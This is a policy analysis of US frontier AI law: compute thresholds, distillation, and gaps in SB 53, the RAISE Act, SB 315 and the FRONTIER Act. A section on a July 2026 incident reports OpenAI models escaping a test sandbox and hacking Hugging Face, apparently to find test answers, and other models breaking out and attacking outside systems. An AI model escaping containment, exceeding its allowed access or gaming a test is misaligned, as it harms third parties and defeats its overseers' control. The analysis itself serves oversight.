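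Most estimates based on newer models are higher. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of ten once all training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho warns that his guess might change from day to day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives factors between 16 and 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method, and a forecast of about 20 for the following year.

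| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for an ability to go from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 2.3 years (15 months to 4 years) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 15 months (7 months to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |

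The higher figures come from picking a level of ability, finding the models that reached it with the least compute, and drawing a line through them. There are often only a handful of such models, and the results can be absurd. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold improvement were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

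Still, the higher figures are probably more appropriate for a legal threshold. MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how soon anyone can reproduce an existing ability with less training compute, and this determines when a model with a dangerous ability can be trained below the threshold. The sixfold estimate leaves out models that learned from larger ones because Ho and colleagues wanted to isolate other kinds of progress, but there is no reason to leave them out when setting a legal threshold.

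*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower decay. It attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large models much more than small ones: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. In the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at today's scale, a good part of the apparent progress in algorithms came from building bigger models, and a limit on the largest runs would also slow the spread of their abilities to smaller ones. But the experiments used fewer than 10^18 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the number in the state laws.

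The two example models used 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.8 × 10^25 operations. At the central estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain per year, a developer using the smaller amount would match the larger model's abilities in about ten months and would still be outside all three state laws.

A model probably trained with less compute than the lower threshold, 10^25 operations, has already outscored models trained with more. At its highest setting, OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scores 2.47 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, compared with 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that both older models exceeded the threshold, and thinks o4-mini probably fell below it because it is small. Part of o4-mini's lead comes from the time it spends thinking before it answers.

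### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer has a large model produce answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. According to Epoch AI, an early example, the language model DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation also works for reasoning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) studied models with up to 14 billion parameters and concluded that at this size, distillation usually gives better results than reinforcement learning, at a much lower training cost.

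The small model's operation count leaves out the work that went into the teacher, unless a law requires counting it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI after training, lists four related ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to get frontier abilities while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an already trained model, or use unusually large amounts of computation when running the model.

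A distilled student model can be cheaper than its teacher but is not normally more capable, so somebody has to train the large model first. A threshold that covers the teacher therefore gives regulators some warning of what small models will soon be able to do, though the warning may be short. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the lag is six to seven months for hacking and other cyber abilities.

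### Reinforcement learning after the main run

An operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more ability than one used for pretraining. Laws that count both towards a single total, as SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act do, give them equal weight.

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a model that outscores one trained with more compute. It scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. It took less training compute because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model, according to an essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the compute that earlier models would have needed for the same scores.

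Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

A law could set a separate threshold for this phase. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, one of which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations in total and any post-training above 10^23. There is little agreement on the right limit, and the four proposals that would ban training above a threshold set it anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

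### Thinking time and teams of agents

A user can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer, which adds nothing to the training count. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the 200-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. Generating a million tokens of reasoning on one problem takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, or one part in 45 million of its training run. Generating a thousand times as many tokens would still take only about one part in 45,000.

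*Beyond Training* notes that even the most detailed technical defence of the European threshold covers only training and leaves computation used afterwards as an open problem. The problem is growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Agents can also divide a task among themselves. Ten thousand copies of the same model, each producing a million tokens, would use 4 × 10^21 operations, only about 0.02 percent of the operations used in the training run. The training count is the same whether or not the group can do something dangerous that one copy cannot.

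There is less evidence on how much groups of agents add than on the other gaps, and none of the estimates above measures how ability grows with the number of agents. In 2025, Epoch AI described many multi-agent set-ups as little more than elaborate prompts, and predicted that developers would start training agents to work together. In July 2026, Phil Trammell argued in a report for the institute that the difficulty of splitting up work and recombining the results may hold back even millions of automated researchers.

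### How many models are over the line

In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and of another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight others had no numerical estimate.

Companies announced about two models above 10^25 a month during 2024. At that pace there would now be around 70, and the true figure is probably higher. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high of 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It counts a base model and its later versions as one, so a law that treats each version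 separately would cover more.

Nobody outside the companies can check these figures well. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. But frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that trend has continued, the largest run is now around 5 × 10^27 operations, or fifty times the threshold in the state laws.

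These numbers add to the case for raising thresholds. Epoch AI says regulators will either face many qualifying models or have to raise the threshold over time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise this threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

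However, training thresholds become less effective over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says a training threshold works only if models below it remain harmless.

A law can keep the number of covered models manageable by defining its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Epoch AI's central projection has only 11 notable models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030. But on current trends a relative threshold would rise about fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls perhaps tenfold, so the gap between them would grow about fiftyfold a year. A relative threshold therefore makes sense for a law about the newest and strongest systems, but very little sense for a law about help with biological weapons.

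### The reply that a threshold is only a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms and say that a threshold is just a first step. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use thresholds because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance for extra attention. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that compute is most useful as an initial metric for choosing which models to evaluate further. *Beyond Training* largely agrees, but adds that a threshold is not a system for governing what happens after training.

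This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. If exceeding the threshold leads only to a closer look, a harmless model passes and its developer loses some time and money. The same answer is much weaker against the complaint that dangerous models can fall below the threshold, because those models never get the closer look.

The reply also fits European law better than American law. CSIS points out that the EU can designate a model below its compute threshold as a systemic risk, which brings the model under the stricter rules. The American state laws have no comparable step, so they don't cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations, whatever those models can do.

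A compute threshold is more defensible for superintelligence, because the concern is about the most advanced systems in the world and compute has driven most of the progress at the frontier. Recursive self-improvement could change that if AI systems doing research quickly found ways to train with much less compute. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but gives a roughly 15 percent chance that automated AI research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in January would then take 10^21 by December, and no threshold a legislature could plausibly write would help much.

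### Testing for abilities instead

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a certain ability, however its developer trained it. This would cover efficient and distilled models, and would come closer to what worries legislators.

The first difficulty is that a test needs a working model, so it cannot trigger any duty before training starts. Scores also vary heavily with the prompt, the software around the model and the computation the model may use while answering, as Ho and colleagues note. A company that doesn't want to be covered could therefore run a weak test and truthfully report the low score.

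Someone also has to choose what to test. A law could set a single cut-off on a general index such as the one Ho and colleagues built, but models with similar overall scores have different strengths. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index and set a record in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of it in software engineering. A model could be unremarkable overall but very good at designing pathogens. Leading models also tend to reach the top of a new benchmark within a year or two, so a law that specified a particular test would soon cover almost every new model.

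Compute and capability can also work together, and it matters a great deal whether a law requires both or accepts either.

| Trigger | Earliest point at which it can apply | Models it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Planning | Efficient newer models, distilled models, and models that become dangerous through long thinking or teamwork |
| Share of the largest known run | Planning | Models with abilities that were at the frontier a year or two ago |
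| Capability test | First usable copy of the weights | Models with dangers that nobody tested for, or that a weak test failed to bring out |
| Both compute and capability | First usable copy of the weights | All the models that either trigger would miss on its own |
| Either compute or capability | Planning for large models, first usable copy for small ones | Small models that nobody tests properly |

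Accepting either trigger leaves the fewest gaps, but someone then has to decide which small models to test. Testing every model would be impractical, because hobbyists and students train new ones every day. A second, lower compute threshold could settle this. For example, developers might have to run a short set of tests for specific dangers on any model above 10^24 operations. The full duties would apply only to models that did badly on those tests or exceeded 10^26 operations. The lower threshold would also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^24 in two years, so the legislature would have to let a regulator lower the threshold.

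## When legal duties begin: training, internal use or release

Compute and revenue thresholds determine which companies a law covers, but most of the duties in the three state laws begin only when a company releases a model or has a serious accident. As of early December 2026, no American law requires a company to tell the government before it starts a large training run. A federal order required this for less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

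### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company that was developing a very large model, or intended to, had to give the federal government three kinds of information:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers
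- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it

The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. A cluster of that capacity takes about 100,000 modern AI chips.

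Because the order covered planned training, the government should have heard about a run before it began. But the reporting rules required only disclosure and gave no official the power to refuse or stop a run.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reporting routine. Every quarter, companies would have had to tell the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about security, ownership and test results, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. If the company in the earlier example had decided in September to start training model B the following February, the bureau would have known by about October.

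The bureau had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

It is hard to judge how well the order worked, because companies reported in confidence and few models were large enough to be covered. xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train, came out in February 2025. xAI probably did much of the training while the order was in force, but there is no public record of what it reported. The states later copied the order's threshold but left out its duty to report planned training runs.

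### What the three state laws require

Only California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is already in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers will not need a safety framework or an audit until January 2028.

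The laws share most of their wording. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Several of these topics concern unreleased models, including how the company protects their weights and how it reviews risks before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

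The company decides what the framework contains. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Still, the duty to comply gives the framework some legal force during training. If a company writes that it will test B at set points in the run and pause if B can help design a pathogen, it breaks the law by ignoring that promise. But it can rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies may well do this. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises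 to pause development at certain danger points.

At release, every frontier developer must publish a report on the model. Smaller developers must include only basic information, such as a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. California and New York leave the use of outside evaluators optional, as CSIS points out, but Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028. The report can come out on the day of release, so the public may get no advance warning.

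Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Large developers must send a state office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Under California's law, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by informing the office, but in New York and Illinois the office has to agree.

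SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for large developers. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis. The other two states allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York and Illinois add one duty that can apply before training. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, has the same rule. In New York, the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and some people to contact, and doesn't have to mention any model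 or training run. A company that has filed can start any number of training runs until the statement is due for renewal, every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

The table sets these duties beside those in the revoked federal order and the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Stage | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | California SB 53 (in force) | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | FRONTIER Act, July version (proposed) |
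|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Report planned runs | Nothing about the run | Ownership statement on file | Large developers register; nothing about the run |
| Training and testing | Report current runs, security and red-team results | Follow own framework; report serious incidents | Same as California, but Illinois frameworks start in 2028 | Follow own framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements; report serious incidents |
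| Internal deployment | Report security of weights and red-team results | Confidential summaries of any risk assessments | Same, on a schedule the state accepts | Report catastrophic risk |
| Release | No separate duty | Publish a report on the model | Same | Same |
| After release | Keep reports up to date | Report serious incidents within 15 days | Report them within 72 hours | Report them to the Commerce Department |

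### What a developer can do without telling anyone

Suppose the company starts training B in February, has usable copies by April, starts using B for the company's own research in May and sells it in September. Under SB 53, the company has nothing to report in February or April. In May it has to follow whatever rules its framework sets for extensive internal use. The first document about B may be a confidential summary that California's Office of Emergency Services receives in the summer. The public gets a report in September, seven months after training began.

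During those months, a large developer under any of the three state laws could do the following without notifying anyone:

- start a training run of any size
- discover that the half-trained model could help someone make a biological weapon, and carry on training it
- lose a copy of the weights to thieves, provided that nobody dies or gets hurt as a result
- lose control of the model, on the same condition

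The company would still have to follow its own framework and could not make misleading statements about the risk. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not need a framework or internal-use summaries.

SB 53 would not require a report if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, unless someone got hurt. According to the legislature's analysis, this condition was a late change, in which legislators narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

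The definitions also leave a gap. A person becomes a frontier developer when they start a large enough training run, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a model causes an accident when its run has reached only 6 × 10^25 operations, a lawyer could argue that it is not yet a frontier model and that the company has nothing to report. The wording allows this reading, though a regulator would probably resist it because the developer intended to pass the threshold.

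### The internal-deployment gap

All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count, and the final text of Illinois's law, *Public Act 104-0538*, also excludes giving it to them mainly for research on the model. A company's own staff are not a third party, so when a thousand employees start using B to write code and run experiments, the company has not deployed it and the duty to publish a report does not apply.

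This would hardly matter for most products, because a company earns nothing from a product it never sells. But if the company used B only internally, to develop C, it would never have to publish a report on B. Recursive self-improvement could happen entirely in unreleased models, and the state could learn of it only from the internal-use summaries.

The summaries have several weaknesses. The duty covers "any assessment" the company makes, so a company that makes few assessments has little to send. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks, but it can choose a light approach. The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could decide that running B on a tenth of its chips is not extensive. According to the legislature's analysis, earlier versions of SB 53 would have made the internal risk assessments public, but the final law keeps them confidential and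 exempts them from public records requests.

It is also unclear what California would do with an alarming internal-use summary. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that provision does not mention these summaries. New York's law lets officials pass on both incident reports and summaries.

Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model might escape its developer's control could help attackers as well as rivals. But confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the summaries are any good.

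### The FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties

The July version of the FRONTIER Act follows the same template, with some improvements. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, it would require large developers to report catastrophic risk arising from their models, "including internal use". If the bill's text matches the summary, the duty depends on the risk itself, so a company could not avoid it by declining to write an assessment.

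The Act would also have the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, so a company could not comply with an empty framework, as it perhaps could in California. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that withheld a required report for 90 days could owe $90 million.

The biggest difference is what counts as an incident. According to the summary, theft of a model's weights and loss of control are reportable even if no one is hurt.

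None of these duties would make a company announce a training run. Large developers would register with the Commerce Department, and the release report would be due before or at release, as in the states. A model under development would come to the department's attention through an incident, a report of internal risk or an auditor. The Act would also bar states from imposing new duties of their own on these subjects, so a state could not fill the gap by requiring companies to report planned runs as part of its transparency rules. (The revised version would not override stronger state laws.)

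### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, and had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking other computers. The models were in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's account, as KQED reports it, they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently because they inferred that the answers to the test might be there. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, and a more capable prototype that it had not released.

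Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Lau and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the agent also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, and this is probably right. The law has four categories of critical safety incident:

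1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury. OpenAI's models broke into other companies, and nobody is known to have taken their weights.
2. A catastrophic risk actually causes harm. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
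3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI did lose control, but there are no reports of anyone being hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth category is the only one that might apply. It is also the only one with an exclusion for evaluations, which covers only those designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion probably would not apply, although KQED says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It is less clear whether the models deceived OpenAI at all. According to public accounts, they exploited a software flaw, which gets around a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. A state lawyer could argue either side, and a reporting duty that depends on such an argument is not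 much use to an emergency office.

| Text | Before the test | During the intrusion | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, if still in force | Report the prototype's training, if above 10^26, and its red-team results | No specific duty | Update the test results |
| SB 53 | Framework covering internal risks; summaries of any internal-use assessments | Follow the framework | Probably no incident report |
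| RAISE Act and SB 315, if fully in force | Same, plus an ownership statement | Follow the framework | Probably no incident report |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Framework covering internal risks | Follow the framework | Probably a report within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Framework meeting federal requirements; report of any catastrophic risk from internal use | Follow the framework | Probably a report of loss of control |

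The entry for the Great American AI Act draft relies on the Future of Privacy Forum, which found that the draft's definition of an incident does not require actual harm. The definition also leaves out deception, which the state laws include.

Only the revoked order would have required OpenAI to tell the government in advance that it was training the prototype. Officials knew about GPT-5.6 because OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. According to Lau and colleagues, the company had delayed the model's full release for about two weeks at the administration's request while CAISI ran tests. That arrangement did not require OpenAI to mention other models it was developing.

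None of these reporting duties would have stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face contained it days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own test, and a deadline that runs from discovery would have started only when OpenAI made that link. OpenAI announced its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so even a 72-hour deadline might have led to only a slightly earlier announcement.

A duty to report would matter more for accidents that a company prefers to keep quiet. When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and KQED pointed out that the others may also have had some. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. By November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to dozens of recent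 incidents in which models had escaped from testing environments and attacked outside systems. SB 53 would probably not have required reports of most of these incidents, unless they caused much more harm than the one at Hugging Face.

### What disclosure can achieve

The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A statute that specified testing methods in 2024 would have barely covered teams of agents, whereas a duty to publish and follow a framework still works when the methods change.

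*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence. It makes the companies, which know the most about the risks, share some of what they know. New York and Illinois have already followed California's model. The study calls SB 53 a critical first step, but says California needs to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement.

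There is little public evidence about how SB 53 works in practice. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until January 2027, and that summary will be anonymous and aggregated. The study treats basic choices as open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Some of its contributors have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, so not all of them are disinterested, though they know the subject well.

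Critics say SB 53 lacks verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do but does not verify that they do it. The critics are right about the law as it stands. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. California has since passed separate laws on licensed verifiers and AI auditors, which may help in time.

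Even a well-verified report makes a model safer only if someone acts on it. Sometimes the company will, because employees, investors and courts can hold it to its published framework. But if the Office of Emergency Services received a summary suggesting that B might evade its developer's control, SB 53's disclosure rules would not let the office order the company to stop using B. Such an order would require an emergency power like the one the FRONTIER Act would create.

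Fast-changing technology is a good reason to keep detailed testing methods out of a statute, but it doesn't explain why the states left out notice of training runs. A notice could give only the run's planned size, its start date and a contact's name, and companies already have to estimate the size to know whether the law covers them. They would reasonably worry about rivals learning their plans, but the states already keep internal-use summaries confidential and could treat these notices the same way. Advance notice would at least let officials ask questions while the company could still change its plans.

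OpenAI now accepts that the law should begin earlier. On 22 August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed before passage, to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Goryachev 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). In November the governor's office recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". AB 1 would enact part of this by requiring an assessment of severe threats before internal use, and Mowshowitz says the bill would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been from the start. SB 27 would go further by imposing a waiting period on new models.

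## Why most proposals leave training alone

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have put duties on developers before they trained a model. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois have adopted since then leave those duties out. The veto is the best single explanation for their absence from state law. Other causes matter more in Congress, which has not passed a bill on frontier AI.

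### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to:

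- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by highly skilled and well-funded attackers
- be able to shut down promptly both the training run and every copy of the model under its control
- write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general

SB 1047 would also have imposed duties before the developer used the model for anything except training and evaluating it. Suppose the company from the earlier example starts training model B in February and puts B to work on its own research in May. Before May, it would have had to assess whether B could cause or help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the company could not have used B for research.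 A senior officer would also have had to send the attorney general a signed statement about B's risks within 30 days of the company first using B. SB 1047 would therefore have closed most of the internal-deployment gap in today's state laws.

The bill did not limit the size of a training run or require permission to start one. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a company that broke the rules, but a company that followed them could have trained a model of any size.

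| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability and a published protocol | Nothing about the run |
| Before internal use | Risk assessment; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Follow own framework; confidential summaries |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
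| Companies that rent out computing power | Identify customers who could train a covered model, and be able to cut them off | No duties |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the run's computing cost, then 30 percent, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models; attorney general | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general |

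For a training run that used $140 million of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported it, and so did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

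In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted any rules to rest on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He still said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act without Congress.

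Newsom's objection to size cannot have been decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and does nothing about smaller models. A crude threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light, so the two decisions are consistent only if the weight of the duties was what mattered to him. His point about high-risk settings makes sense for a model that sorts job applications or reads X-rays, but it does not help with a model that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, before anyone has put it to use.

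In a press release on the California State Senate website, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an unnecessary and dangerous gamble. Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state work out its approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the experts promised to draw on a broad range of evidence, from historical cases to simulations. Their early suggestions, according to CalMatters, included outside evaluation of advanced models, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly a system for telling the government when a company develops dangerous capabilities.

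Wiener praised the suggestions and wrote SB 53 as a scaled-down successor. It kept the whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, but dropped nearly everything that applied before training. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology industry lobbying. The expert group may have contributed to the loss of these provisions. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* criticizes the group's report for saying nothing of substance on liability and for coming out too late in the legislative year for anyone to fix the omission.

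New York and Illinois then adopted most of SB 53's wording. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act also copies some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. The veto therefore influenced three state laws and a federal draft.

### A legal habit of waiting for the product

American law mostly applies only after somebody sells a product, uses it or hurts someone with it. Injured people can sue, and consumer agencies punish deceptive sellers. Even the Food and Drug Administration, the usual example of a strict regulator, mainly decides whether a company may test a drug on people and then sell it, and does not license a chemist's early experiments.

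Legislators have carried this habit over to AI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that states have traditionally handled the harms consumers suffer from AI products, while frontier development raises national security concerns that suit a single federal framework. A state legislator who thinks this way will write a bill about chatbots and leave training to Congress, which has so far passed no law on it.

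Still, American law allows rules on an activity before any sale. A company needs a federal licence to build a nuclear reactor, and a laboratory that keeps certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government even if it never sells anything. Both activities can kill people whether or not a product reaches the market. Legal habit explains why legislators think of release first, but it is a poor reason to regulate only release once a model can do damage during testing.

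### Free speech and open weights

The First Amendment protects speech from government control, and an AI company could argue that training a model is a step towards producing speech. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that AI output generally deserves protection. They reasoned that a program has no rights of its own, but its users have a right to read what it writes and to use it to express themselves, and its creators may have rights too. On this view, a law that stops a company from building a better model also restricts what people can read and say.

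Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the opposite view. He argues that chatbot output is not protected speech because no person is communicating through it, so lawmakers can regulate such output when it is dangerous, much as they regulate other dangerous things. He worries that treating chatbot output as speech would make many AI safety laws nearly impossible to defend in court.

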